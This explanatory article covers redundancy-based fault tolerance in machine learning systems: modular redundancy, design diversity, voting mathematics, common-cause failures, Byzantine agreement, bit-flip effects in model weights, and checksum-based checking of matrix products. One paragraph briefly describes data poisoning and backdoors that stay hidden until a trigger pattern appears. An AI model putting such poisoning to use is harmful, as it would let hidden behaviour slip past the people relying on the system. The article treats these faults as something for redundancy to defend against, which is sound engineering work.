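# Redundancy-based fault tolerance in machine learning systems

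## What is redundancy, and which faults of a machine learning system can it address?

Redundancy means giving a system more parts, information or working time than it would need if nothing went wrong. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by specialists from the aviation, railway and car industries, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) call an element redundant if removing it would not change the function that the system performs. Engineers use redundancy for fault tolerance, which means keeping a service correct while part of the system is faulty. Machine learning systems run on chips and ordinary software, so they have the faults of both, and most of the same remedies apply. They also have faults of their own, because a machine learning model learns its behaviour from example data instead of following instructions written by a programmer.

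### Fault, error and failure

Dependable computing distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, internal or visible to users, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or hypothesised cause of an error.

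A car might have a camera, a neural network that marks the pedestrians in each image, and a controller that brakes based on those marks. Suppose radiation flips one bit in the memory that holds the network's weights, the numbers set by training. The flipped bit is a fault. It lies dormant until the network uses that weight, and then it produces an error, a wrong number inside the network. Often the error doesn't affect the output, but if it causes the network to miss a person in the road, the network has failed. That failure is a fault in the larger system, because the braking controller now has incorrect information. The car itself fails only if it does not brake. Redundancy can interrupt this sequence at any stage.

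In machine learning, "error" usually means the distance between a model's outputs and the right answers, as in "error rate", but in the terms used here, a wrong output is a failure of the model.

### The four kinds

In *Trustworthy AI Systems from Untrustworthy Components*, Kharchenko and Odarushchenko apply four kinds of redundancy to AI systems: structural redundancy, version redundancy, temporal redundancy, and dynamic reconfiguration.

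Structural redundancy adds copies of a component, or extra check information, alongside the original. In dual modular redundancy (DMR), two chips in the car could run the same network on the same image while a circuit compares the results. If the results differ, the comparison shows an error but doesn't identify the faulty chip, so the car can only fall back to a safe state. Triple modular redundancy (TMR) adds a third chip and a voter, the part that compares the outputs and chooses one. The voter can take the majority, which masks the error and keeps the detector working.

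Checksums are also a form of redundancy. A checksum is a small number computed from a larger block of data, such as the sum of a row of weights. The system computes it again later and compares the result with the stored value. Older taxonomies list checksums and error-correcting codes separately as information redundancy, because they add information rather than a whole component, but both do much the same job as a second copy. For example, a checksum over the weights could reveal the flipped bit without a second chip.

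Version redundancy, also called design diversity, uses several differently built components for the same task. The car might carry a second detector with a different architecture and different training images, or one that uses radar. The faults that the versions protect against depend on how they differ. According to Delseny and colleagues, different training sets protect against corrupted training data, different kinds of model against the weaknesses of a particular model, different software frameworks against framework faults, and different sensors against local weaknesses of the component. Two detectors that differ only in their framework still share every gap in their training data.

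In temporal redundancy, the same component repeats the task and the system compares or votes on the results. The car would run its network twice on each image before the next one arrives. This needs no second chip, but it doubles the computing time, and a braking system has little time to spare.

Dynamic reconfiguration changes which components are active at run time. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, lists four steps: diagnose the fault, isolate the faulty component, switch in a spare or reassign its tasks, and update the system's records. The car could move its detector to a spare chip or, if it has none, slow down and rely on radar. Reconfiguration can't detect faults by itself, so it needs a comparison, a checksum or some other monitor to trigger it. A voter needs a monitor too, because the voted output of three detectors stays the same when one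 fails, which hides the fault until a second fails. Practical systems therefore generally combine masking with error detection.

### From relays to trained models

Avižienis, Laprie and Randell trace the idea of redundancy to Dionysius Lardner's 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine. Lardner held that the surest check on a calculation was to have separate and independent computers repeat it, and that the check was even stronger if they used different methods. His article therefore describes both structural and version redundancy.

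The builders of the first electronic computers duplicated and triplicated circuits because the parts were unreliable. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) provided a theory in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, five lectures at the California Institute of Technology that were published in 1956. His "organisms" are circuits and his "organs" are the gates inside them, each of which gives a wrong output with some probability. He treated error as an essential part of the process, not an outside accident. One of his building blocks, the majority organ, outputs the value that most of its inputs share. In his multiplexing technique, a bundle of lines carries each signal, and restoring organs repeatedly bring a bundle with a few wrong lines back towards agreement. Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in a university presentation of the lectures,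 summarise the result as showing that enough redundancy can drive the probability of error towards zero. However, the gates must be reliable enough to begin with, and their errors must be largely independent, a condition that has been a problem for later extensions of the idea.

Redundancy for software became pressing once software, rather than hardware, caused most of the trouble. The computer scientist Brian Randell argued in 1975 that hardware breakdowns were only one source of unreliability, and a shrinking one. *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (De Florio and Blondia, 2008) cites a count in which software faults caused 81% of the outages of US switching systems in 1992. A copy of a program has the same bugs as the original, so redundancy for software needs different programs. *Data Diversity* (Ammann and Knight) names two main techniques. In a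 recovery block, one program runs first and an acceptance test checks its result. If the result fails the test, the system returns to its earlier state and runs an alternative program. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in *N-version programming* (1978), several programs written for the same task run in parallel and a voter takes the majority result. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, puts the minimum at three versions and adds that the whole unit fails if there is no majority.

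Researchers have long disagreed about how much multi-version programming improves reliability. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1985) concluded from their experiment that any estimate of its reliability must account for dependent errors, in which versions fail together. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence of some improvement over a single version but no agreement about its size.

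Both techniques apply to trained models almost unchanged. *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems* (Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues, 2021) describes recovery blocks, in which a second model takes the input when a check rejects the first model's output, and voting among different models. The second model in a recovery block may be a simpler one used only to keep the system running.

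### Six classes of fault

Transient hardware faults are temporary and have external causes. *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence* (Moskalenko, Kharchenko et al., 2023) lists radiation, electromagnetic interference and voltage variations that disturb a chip's clock signal, any of which can corrupt a network's weights or calculations. Permanent hardware faults persist and come from worn-out components or manufacturing defects that testing missed. Intermittent faults are internal defects that become active only under certain conditions. Any hardware fault can cause silent data corruption (SDC), which is a wrong result without any error signal.

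Software bugs can occur in the code around the model, such as the routine that resizes the camera image, or in the code beneath it, such as the library that runs the network. Programmers call a bug a Bohrbug if the same input and starting state always trigger it, and a Heisenbug if it depends on rare combinations of timing, load and internal state. The difference matters for redundancy because a second attempt may well avoid a Heisenbug.

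Faults learned from data are in the model itself. If the training images contain hardly any wheelchair users, the detector may overlook them even though every chip and line of code is sound. Inputs unlike the training data are a separate class because the trigger comes from outside, for example when a car drives into a snowstorm but its training covered only clear weather. A similar failure occurred in classical software on flight 501 of the Ariane 5 rocket, which used software that had passed thorough testing for Ariane 4. De Florio and Blondia relate that the software contained a dormant design fault, which the new rocket's different operating conditions exposed, at a loss of about 370 million euros.

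The last class is deliberate attacks. *Robust Machine Learning Systems* (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them from reliability threats by the presence of an attacker. An adversarial input is an image with small, usually imperceptible changes that make the network misclassify it. Poisoning corrupts the training data, and a backdoor is a behaviour introduced by poisoning that stays hidden until the input contains a chosen pattern. Shafique and colleagues report earlier work in which poisoning with noisy image patches completely hid a person from an object detector. The classes overlap, since a poisoned model has a learned fault that someone introduced deliberately.

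The table shows how the four kinds of redundancy relate to these classes. For attacks, it covers only those made through data and inputs. An attacker who disturbs the chip's power supply causes a hardware fault, which the first two rows cover.

| Class of fault | Structural redundancy | Version redundancy | Temporal redundancy | Dynamic reconfiguration (once something has detected the error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
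| Transient hardware fault | Two copies or a checksum detect; three copies mask | Detects or masks | Two runs detect; three runs mask | A restart or reload clears the error |
| Permanent hardware fault | Detects or masks, with copies on separate hardware | Detects or masks, with versions on separate hardware | – | A spare takes over |
| Software bug | Elusive bugs only | Detects or masks bugs that the versions do not share | Elusive bugs only | A restart clears elusive bugs; a different program can replace a solidly faulty one |
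| Fault learned from data | – | Detects or masks mistakes that the models do not share | – | A differently built fallback takes over |
| Input unlike the training data | – | Disagreement may reveal it; another sensor may mask it | – | Fallback or safe mode |
| Attack through data or inputs | – | Detects or masks if the attack misleads only some versions | – | Fallback or safe mode |

The cell for permanent hardware faults is empty because a circuit stuck at one value gives the same wrong number on both runs. Comparing the results does not reveal the fault unless the second run happens to use different circuits.

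For learned faults, the structural and temporal cells are both empty because neither kind of redundancy changes the model. Three copies of the detector hold the same weights, and three runs perform the same arithmetic. If one copy overlooks the wheelchair user, all of them do, and the vote is unanimous. Kharchenko and Odarushchenko note that backup channels and repeated calculations reproduce design faults in general. The result is a common-cause failure, in which several redundant components fail together for the same reason. Myllyaho and colleagues excluded voting among identical copies from the designs they studied because they could not see how it would help.

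The cells for unfamiliar inputs and attacks are empty for the same reason. Every copy receives the same snow-covered scene, and an image altered to mislead one copy also misleads the others. This assumes exact repetition. A repeat can catch a mistake if something changes between the two attempts, as when a language model that draws its words at random gives a different answer on a second run, or a camera delivers a new frame a moment later.

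The filled cells show only what is possible in principle. Different models sometimes disagree even when the hardware is working correctly, so their disagreement is weaker evidence of a flipped bit than a mismatch between identical copies. The last column depends on detecting the fault, which is hardest in the lower three rows. Delseny and colleagues describe monitors that compare live inputs with the training data or check for unusual activity inside the network, but in 2021 they considered these a research topic without guaranteed reliability. A system's coverage is the probability that it detects and correctly handles a fault once the fault has occurred. According to Avižienis and colleagues, coverage falls short either because the protective mechanism is faulty or because its designers made wrong assumptions about the faults, for example that failures would be independent when they actually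 share a common cause.

### Why a learned fault is unlike a bug

A programmer who suspects a bug compares the program with its specification, but no complete specification exists for a pedestrian detector. Delseny and colleagues try to write one, starting from a dictionary that defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot. That excludes people in wheelchairs, so they replace "pedestrian" with "person". The dictionary defines "person" as "human", which doesn't help an engineer write a rule about pixels. They concede that any non-mathematical definition has this weakness. It does more harm in machine learning, because people use the technique precisely where the gap between the concept and the data is wide. The training set then has to serve as part of the specification, so anything missing from it is also missing from the standard for testing the model.

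The second difference is that even a correctly built model is sometimes wrong. Myllyaho and colleagues call machine learning systems faulty "not by design, but by paradigm" because a model is a statistical approximation. Even if it is right on 99% of inputs, the question remains which inputs make up the other 1%. Their evidence comes from five interviews with software architects about practice, which do not test this claim, but the claim follows from how such models work. Better training reduces errors but does not eliminate them, and there is no faulty line of code to correct. Retraining on new data can also introduce new mistakes.

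Suppose the car's specification requires the detector to find 99% of pedestrians, and it does. The detector still meets the specification when it misses the hundredth, so whether the detector or the specification failed is a matter of judgement. The pedestrian is in the same danger either way, and the surrounding system has to provide the protection. A voter in that system has no correct answer to compare the detector's output with, only the outputs of other models, each of which is also wrong on some inputs.

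## When does voting among several components reduce errors?

A voter that can only compare outputs may still do better than any one component, provided that the components are usually right and tend to fail on different occasions. The calculation is short for three components that answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian. Let r be the probability that a component is right, and suppose that the three fail independently, so that a failure of one makes a failure of another neither more nor less likely. The majority is right if all three are right, with probability r³, or if exactly two are right, with probability 3r²(1 − r), since any of the three may be the odd one out. Adding these gives

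R = r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³.

For r = 0.9, R is 0.972, so voting cuts failures from 10% to 2.8%. With five such components, R rises to 0.991, and it approaches 1 as more are added. When r is below 0.5, voting increases errors. If each component is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%. Political theorists know this result as the Condorcet jury theorem.

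The arrangement of the votes also affects the error rate. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) compares a single vote among nine language-model workers with a hierarchy, in which three groups of three vote separately and a second vote is taken among the three group verdicts. If each worker is correct with probability r = 0.9 and failures are independent, the single vote fails on 0.09% of inputs and the hierarchy on 0.23%. The hierarchy fails more often because four wrong votes are enough to decide the outcome when two fall in each of two groups, while the single vote fails only if at least five are wrong.

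The formula for R assumes a perfect voter. If the voter works with probability v, the system has reliability vR, and with r = 0.9 it beats a single component only if v is above 0.926. The formula also assumes equally good components. If one is right 95% of the time and the other two 70%, their majority is right only 88.9% of the time, so using the first one alone would be better. On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 language models scored 0.843, while the best single model scored 0.905. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) attributes the shortfall to shared mistakes.

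When there are more than two possible answers, voting may help even if each component is right less than half the time, because the wrong votes are spread over several answers and the right answer can win without a majority. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a mathematical study of groups of language-model agents, therefore treats the yes-or-no formula as the pessimistic case.

### Two components or three

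Two components with r = 0.9 disagree on 18% of images (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Comparing their outputs doesn't show which one is right, so the designer has to decide in advance what the system does when they disagree. In a one-of-two arrangement, the car brakes if either detector reports a pedestrian. Littlewood and colleagues describe a plant protection system in which either of two channels can order a shutdown. In a two-of-two arrangement, both detectors must report a pedestrian before the car brakes, and in a two-of-three arrangement, any two must.

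The table is calculated on the assumption that each detector misses 10% of pedestrians and reports a pedestrian in 10% of empty images, independently of the others. A missed pedestrian is a dangerous wrong output, while a false report causes needless braking, which is a loss of service.

| Arrangement | Pedestrians missed (wrong output) | Needless braking on empty images (lost service) |
|---|---|---|
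| One detector | 10% | 10% |
| One-of-two | 1% | 19% |
| Two-of-two | 19% | 1% |
| Two-of-three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

One-of-two therefore suits tasks where one answer is safe and an unnecessary stop does little harm. Adding a third detector lowers the figures in both columns, although neither becomes as low as the better figure for a pair.

If neither answer is safe, a pair can give no output when its members disagree. It then gives a right answer 81% of the time, a wrong one 1% of the time and none the remaining 18%. The pair gives fewer wrong answers than a majority of three, but service is lost whenever it gives no output. Adding a second pair can restore some of that service. In the self-checking design that Littlewood and colleagues describe, a pair goes out of service when its two versions disagree and the other pair carries on, so the system survives the failure of any one of the four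 versions.

### Common causes

All these figures depend on independent failures, but three chips on the same power supply may well fail together. Let p = 1 − r be the probability that a component fails, and take p = 0.001. If the failures are independent, a majority of three fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 3 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose instead that a tenth of each component's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once. This cause alone makes the system fail with probability 10⁻⁴. The other failures, with probability 0.0009 per component, make the system fail only when at least two coincide by chance, which adds about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. The total is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, or 34 times the independent figure. The system still fails only about a tenth as often as a single component, but adding more components would hardly help, since it would reduce only the part due to chance.

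Reliability engineers call the fraction of a component's failures that come from common causes the β-factor. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites earlier work on hardware that has some data supporting values between 0.07 and 0.4. In an example from that work, a two-of-three system must have a failure probability below 10⁻³. If the components failed independently, each could have a failure probability of up to 0.018, but realistic common causes lower that limit to 0.005.

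A fixed β-factor implies that better components have proportionally fewer shared failures. Littlewood questioned this because work that removes faults unique to one component may leave shared faults in place, which would raise β as the components improve. He found little hard evidence either way.

A common cause may also raise every component's chance of failure without making failure certain. Littlewood describes a model by Hughes (1987) in which two identical cooling pumps start up in conditions that vary from one occasion to the next. If one pump fails, the conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail as well.

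### Inputs that are hard for every version

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) makes a similar argument about programs written by separate teams. It treats each program as a random draw from all the programs that teams might write for the task. The probability that such a program fails on input x is θ(x), which measures how difficult x is. The average of θ(x) over the inputs that occur in use is p, the failure probability of a single program.

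Teams that work separately produce independent draws. On a given input x, two versions therefore both fail with probability θ(x)². Taking the average E over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var θ,

where Var θ is the variance of the difficulty. A variance cannot be negative, so two versions fail together at least as often as the independent prediction p², and exactly as often only if every input is equally difficult. Separate development therefore does not lead to independent failures. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, and the probability that the second also fails rises from p to p + Var θ/p.

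Suppose that θ, the probability that a detector fails on a given image, is 0.5 for the 1% of images taken in dense fog and 0.001 for the rest. A single detector then fails on about 0.0060 of all images. Two detectors fail together on 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001², or about 0.0025, which is 70 times the 0.000036 predicted by assuming independence. A majority vote of three detectors lowers the failure rate only from 0.0060 to 0.0050. The vote removes almost all failures on clear images, but it doesn't reduce the failure rate in fog, where 3θ² − 2θ³ = 3 × 0.5² − 2 × 0.5³ = 0.5. Adding more detectors can't bring the total below 0.0050.

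If the failure probability θ in fog is 0.6, adding detectors can increase the failure rate. One detector fails on 0.0070 of all images, a majority of three on 0.0065, a majority of five on 0.0068 and a majority of seven on 0.0071. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in their examples, where the best number of versions was finite. They proved that a majority is better than a single version on average if θ(x) is no more than 0.5 for practically every input. An average failure probability below 0.5 guarantees this improvement when failures are independent, but not when θ varies between inputs.

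They had no measurements of θ, so they chose distributions they considered plausible. In one of these, no version fails on 98.98% of inputs, θ never exceeds 0.1, and the average failure probability is 2 × 10⁻⁴. Five versions cut failures about a hundredfold, whereas the independence formula predicts a reduction of more than a hundred-thousandfold. Reaching a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ takes seventeen versions instead of the five the formula predicts. These numbers illustrate how large the error from assuming independence could be, but they are not estimates for real software.

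For hand-written programs, θ(x) is almost impossible to measure, because a project would need many versions of the same program. It is easier to measure for a language model that draws its words at random, because the model can answer the same question many times, and each answer is an independent draw from the same distribution. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, used this property to predict the results of votes among up to 30 answers from one model. As the number of answers grows, the vote converges on the model's most common answer to each question, so voting reduces errors on questions where that answer is right and increases them where it is wrong. Across 13 models, the prediction was within 0.5 percentage points of the measured accuracy on average. On school mathematics problems, a single answer was right 34.3% of the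 time and a vote among five was right 34.1% of the time, although at least one of 30 answers was right for 54.4% of the problems.

### Versions built by different methods

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all teams find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended it to versions built by deliberately different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The probability that one version of each kind fails on the same input is

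P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. A pair with negative covariance does better than independent versions would.

Suppose the second detector uses radar, which works well in fog (θ = 0.001) but has θ = 0.5 on a different 1% of scenes, such as those crowded with metal objects. Each detector still fails on 0.0060 of all inputs, but both fail together on 0.000011 of them. This is less than a third of the rate expected if their failures were independent, and about 1/230 of the rate for two camera detectors.

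According to Littlewood and colleagues, nobody can currently justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system before measuring it. They cite calculations by Littlewood and Miller, which gave a positive correlation for one set of experimental programs and a negative correlation for another, and describe the negative case as rather contrived. If the versions are equally reliable, a mixed pair is usually more reliable than a pair built by one method, even when the covariance is positive. If method B produces much less reliable versions than method A, two versions built by A may be the better choice.

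Mixing methods does not help in every majority vote. Suppose three separate groups of inputs each make up 1% of the total. Versions built by methods A and B always fail on the first group, those built by B and C on the second, and those built by A and C on the third. Each version then fails on 2% of inputs, but a majority vote among one version from each method fails on all 3%. A vote among three versions built by method A would fail on only 2%. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best mix in two-of-three systems that does not rely on conditions impossible to verify in practice.

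Both models also describe averages over all the versions that teams might have built, so a particular system may be more or less reliable than the average. In Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs, two-of-three systems were on average ten times more reliable than single versions, but some were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

### The effective number of votes

Many studies of language models express the dependence between components as a single number, ρ, the average correlation between the failures of two components. It is 0 for independent failures and 1 if all components always fail together. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives an effective number of votes from it. The average of N votes has a variance of p(1 − p)/N if the votes are independent. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, because every pair of votes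 contributes a covariance. The same variance would result from

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Eight votes with ρ = 0.3 amount to 8/3.1, or about 2.6. However many votes the system adds, N_eff stays below 1/ρ, which is 3.3 in this case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) takes its title from applying the formula to nine language models that act as judges.

The correlation is Eckhardt and Lee's variance divided by p(1 − p), or ρ = Var θ/(p(1 − p)). Fortuna and Bertalanič give this formula for repeated answers from one model, and it also holds for versions drawn at random. In the fog example, ρ is about 0.41.

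N_eff is the number of independent voters whose average vote would have the same variance, but it does not determine how often the majority is wrong. That depends on how often more than half the components fail on the same input, which cannot be worked out from the average correlation between pairs. In each case below, a single component fails on 20% of inputs, ρ is 0.3 and N_eff cannot exceed 3.3. The last column gives the failure rate that the majority approaches as the number of components grows.

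| How the failures are spread | Single component | Very large majority |
|---|---|---|
| θ is 0.44 on 45% of inputs and 0 on the rest | 20% | 0% |
| On 30% of inputs all components copy one vote; otherwise they fail independently | 20% | 6% |
| θ is 0.6 on 23% of inputs and 0.08 on the rest | 20% | 23% |

*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) uses the copying arrangement in the second row to show that a limit on N_eff does not limit the benefit of majority voting in the same way. In the third row, voting makes the system worse because most components fail on the hard inputs. Treating the system as three independent voters would predict a failure rate of 10.4%, which is wrong in all three cases.

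The correlation ρ limits how much voting can change accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a majority vote among a very large number of components differs in accuracy from a single component by at most 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). With p = 0.2, the limit is about 22 percentage points for ρ = 0.3 and about 3 for ρ = 0.9. A high correlation is therefore good evidence that voting will make little difference, but a low one does not guarantee an improvement.

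*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) gives an exact formula for the remaining failure rate, assuming that a hidden, normally distributed factor affects all models equally. If the models are right 80% of the time and have a hidden correlation of 0.3, the failure rate cannot fall below about 6%, even with the best possible rule for combining the answers. The hidden correlation is between the variables behind the failures, so a correlation measured between the failures themselves cannot be used directly in the formula.

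### Components that send conflicting messages

If a trusted voter receives one output from each component, 2f + 1 components are enough to outvote f faulty ones, so three are enough for a single fault. More are necessary if the components have to reach agreement by exchanging messages and a faulty one may send different messages to different recipients. Computer scientists call such arbitrary or malicious behaviour a Byzantine fault. Suppose detector A votes to brake and B votes to continue, while C, which is faulty, tells A that it votes to brake and tells B that it votes to continue. A and B each count a majority of two for their own vote, so A brakes and B continues, although both followed the rules.

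deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, restate the classical result that agreement despite f Byzantine faults takes at least 3f + 1 components, of which 2f + 1 must support a decision. One fault therefore requires four components and the support of three. The system can't wait for all four, because the faulty one may never reply. Any two groups of three out of four have at least two members in common, and at least one of these is sound. Since a sound component does not support two conflicting decisions, both cannot pass. With only three components, a system that waits for two replies may get two groups whose only common member is the faulty one.

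The bound matters for models on separate servers or vehicles that have no common voter. It is not a reason to add a fourth chip to three that are wired to one reliable voter inside a car. deVadoss and Artzt propose the Byzantine scheme for AI models in general and recommend models that differ in design and training data. In one of their examples, a car has five decision modules. Four take an object for a plastic bag, the fifth takes it for a person, and the car drives on. They present this as the vote overruling a mistaken module, but the protocol would give the same result if the fifth module were right. The protocol guarantees that the sound components agree, and every model that shares a learned mistake counts towards f.

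## What do duplicated hardware and checksums protect?

Extra copies and checksums protect a trained model's stored weights and the arithmetic performed on them. They require memory, time or chip area, so it matters which hardware faults affect the output. Most flipped bits never change a network's answer, and flips in a few bit positions within a number cause most of the harm.

### How a flipped bit spreads

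Language models usually compute with 16-bit numbers. In the float16 format, one bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent, which sets the scale, and ten hold the mantissa, which sets the digits. If a weight is 0.5, flipping its lowest mantissa bit gives about 0.5005, flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the highest exponent bit (bit 14) gives 32,768. Nearly all weights lie between −2 and 2, where bit 14 is 0, so flipping it makes them far larger. If the weight's absolute value is at least 1 but less than 2, the flip produces infinity or NaN ("not a number"), which marks an undefined result. The lower exponent bits are often 1, and flipping a 1 to 0 only shrinks the weight, which at worst amounts to deleting it.

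The bfloat16 format has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits, so it covers a wider range than float16 but with less precision. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

A wrong weight gives a wrong product, which the network adds to many others and passes on to the next layer. Several operations along the way can reduce or remove the error. In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) simulated the circuits of an accelerator that multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds up the products in 32-bit registers. After each sum, the accelerator rounds the result back to 8 bits, which discards errors in the lowest bits and clips very large values. The ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, removes further errors.

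Flips in the 8-bit registers hardly ever changed the network's classification. Flips in the 32-bit accumulators changed it in up to about 25% of cases for a simple three-layer network that reads handwritten digits, but in at most 2.5% for LeNet, a convolutional network doing the same task. For a LeNet trained on small colour photographs, they changed it in up to 30% of cases. Jonckers and colleagues attribute this increase to the model's lower accuracy (70.8% on photographs, against 98.6% on digits), which meant that smaller numerical errors could change its decision. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues, 2025) also reports that 32-bit values were the most sensitive. These values leave most of their high bits unused, and flipping one of those bits adds an enormous amount to the value.

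In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits in three language models of roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters while the models worked on thirteen kinds of task. A random flip lowered average accuracy by at most about 5 percentage points. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Microsoft's Phi model scored 84.0% without faults. Flipping bit 14 lowered its score to 62.8%, while flips at any other position left it above 80%.

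The damage also depends on where the flip occurs. These models consist of about 30 similar blocks in sequence, and errors in the last three or four did the most damage because few operations remained to absorb them. Within the final block, the most vulnerable layer was the one that compresses a long list of numbers into a short one. Faults there lowered Phi's BoolQ score to 76.8%. Huang and colleagues explain that compression concentrates an error, while a layer that expands the list spreads it out.

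A computation fault affects one pass through the network, but a flipped weight affects every pass until the system reloads that weight. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, a computation fault while the model processed the prompt lowered the average score from 42.4% to 40.2%, and a flipped weight lowered it to 38.2%. On multiple-choice questions, computation faults were most harmful while the model produced its first word, which is usually the answer. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks ("experts") for each word, were less affected by flipped weights because many of the flips hit unused experts.

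All these results come from fault injection and depend on where the experimenter injects the fault. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, distinguish three levels for injecting faults: the numbers in the network, the processor's instructions, and its registers and other components. Huang and colleagues injected faults into the numbers, which is fast but ignores how a fault in the chip produces a wrong number.

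### Copies of the hardware and of the weights

Dual and triple modular redundancy don't require knowing a network's weak spots, because they compare everything, but they add a lot of computation and memory. In *V-ABFT*, Gao, Hua and Chen (2026) put the overhead of duplicated matrix multiplication at more than 200%, well above the 100% that a second execution alone would suggest. Storing every weight three times would increase the memory needed for the image classifier AlexNet from 242 to 726 megabytes.

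If most bit flips are harmless, it may be enough to triplicate the weights that matter most. Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025), in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, choose these weights using layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining a network's decisions. It starts with a score at the output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a score of 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. The method uses this technique to rank the weights, stores the top 1% three times, and takes a majority vote among the copies whenever the network uses one of these weights.

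When classifying handwritten digits under injected faults, AlexNet lost at most 2% of its accuracy if the copies protected the 1% of weights with the highest relevance. Accuracy fell below 30% when the copies protected the 1% with the largest values, and it was even lower when the weights were chosen at random. Soroush and colleagues also measured how much memory each method needed to limit the loss to 5% at a rate of one flip per 10,000 weights.

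| Method | Extra memory, AlexNet | Extra memory, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Triplicate all weights | 200% | 200% |
| Triplicate the largest weights | 21% | 16% |
| Triplicate the most relevant weights | 1% | 1% |

The figures in the last row look too low, since two extra copies of 1% of the weights would take 2%.

The accuracy results may not hold for other faults either. The published algorithm injects faults into the critical weights, which are the ones that have copies, and always flips bit 29 of a 32-bit number, the second-highest exponent bit. In ordinary weights below 2 this bit is already 1, so the flip divides the weight by 2⁶⁴ and in effect deletes it. Relevance scores are a sensible guide to which deletions would reduce accuracy, but a poorer guide to flips of the highest exponent bit, which can turn an unimportant weight into the largest number in the network. Copying weights also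 protects only the memory, so voting among the copies cannot detect a wrong result from a multiplier.

Vinck and colleagues reduced the need for redundant hardware by injecting faults during training, so that the network learned to work despite them. When a 1% loss in accuracy was allowed, the image classifier MobileNetV2 withstood three times as many faults as after ordinary training, and a smaller network withstood 50% more. Training became unstable when they injected faults into the 32-bit values, the most sensitive part, so they assumed that hardware would protect those.

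### Checking a matrix product with sums

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, and checking a matrix product takes much less computation than producing it. Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), which Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced in 1984, compares the sums of the product's rows with the same sums computed directly from the input matrices.

Let matrix A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Before multiplying, the system forms two sums for each row of B:

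- the plain sums, 5 + 6 = 11 and 7 + 8 = 15;
- the weighted sums, which count the second column twice, 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 7 + 2 × 8 = 23.

Multiplying A by the plain sums gives the expected row sums of C, which are 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. Multiplying A by the weighted sums gives 63 and 143. Suppose a fault flips one bit of the last entry of C, changing it from 50 to 114. The system adds up the rows of C and compares the results with the expected sums.

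| Row of C | Entries | Plain sum expected | Plain sum found | Weighted sum expected | Weighted sum found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19, 22 | 41 | 41 | 63 | 63 |
| 2 | 43, 114 | 93 | 157 | 143 | 271 |

The plain sum of row 2 is 64 too high, so the row contains an error of 64. The weighted sum is 128 too high. Since 128/64 = 2, the wrong entry is in column 2, and subtracting 64 from it restores the correct value of 50.

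For matrices this small, the checks take as much work as the product. But the work of multiplying two n × n matrices grows with n³, while the work of checking the result grows only with n², so for n = 4096 the checks add well under 1% to the arithmetic. Measured overheads are higher because the system must also move the data for the checks through memory and decide how large a difference to accept.

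The method assumes at most one error per row. Errors of +64 and −64 in the same row would leave the plain sum unchanged. The method also checks only the multiplication, not the input matrices. If a bit flips in one of B's weights before the system computes the sums of B, both sides of the comparison use the wrong weight and still agree. Sums computed when the model was loaded would reveal the change.

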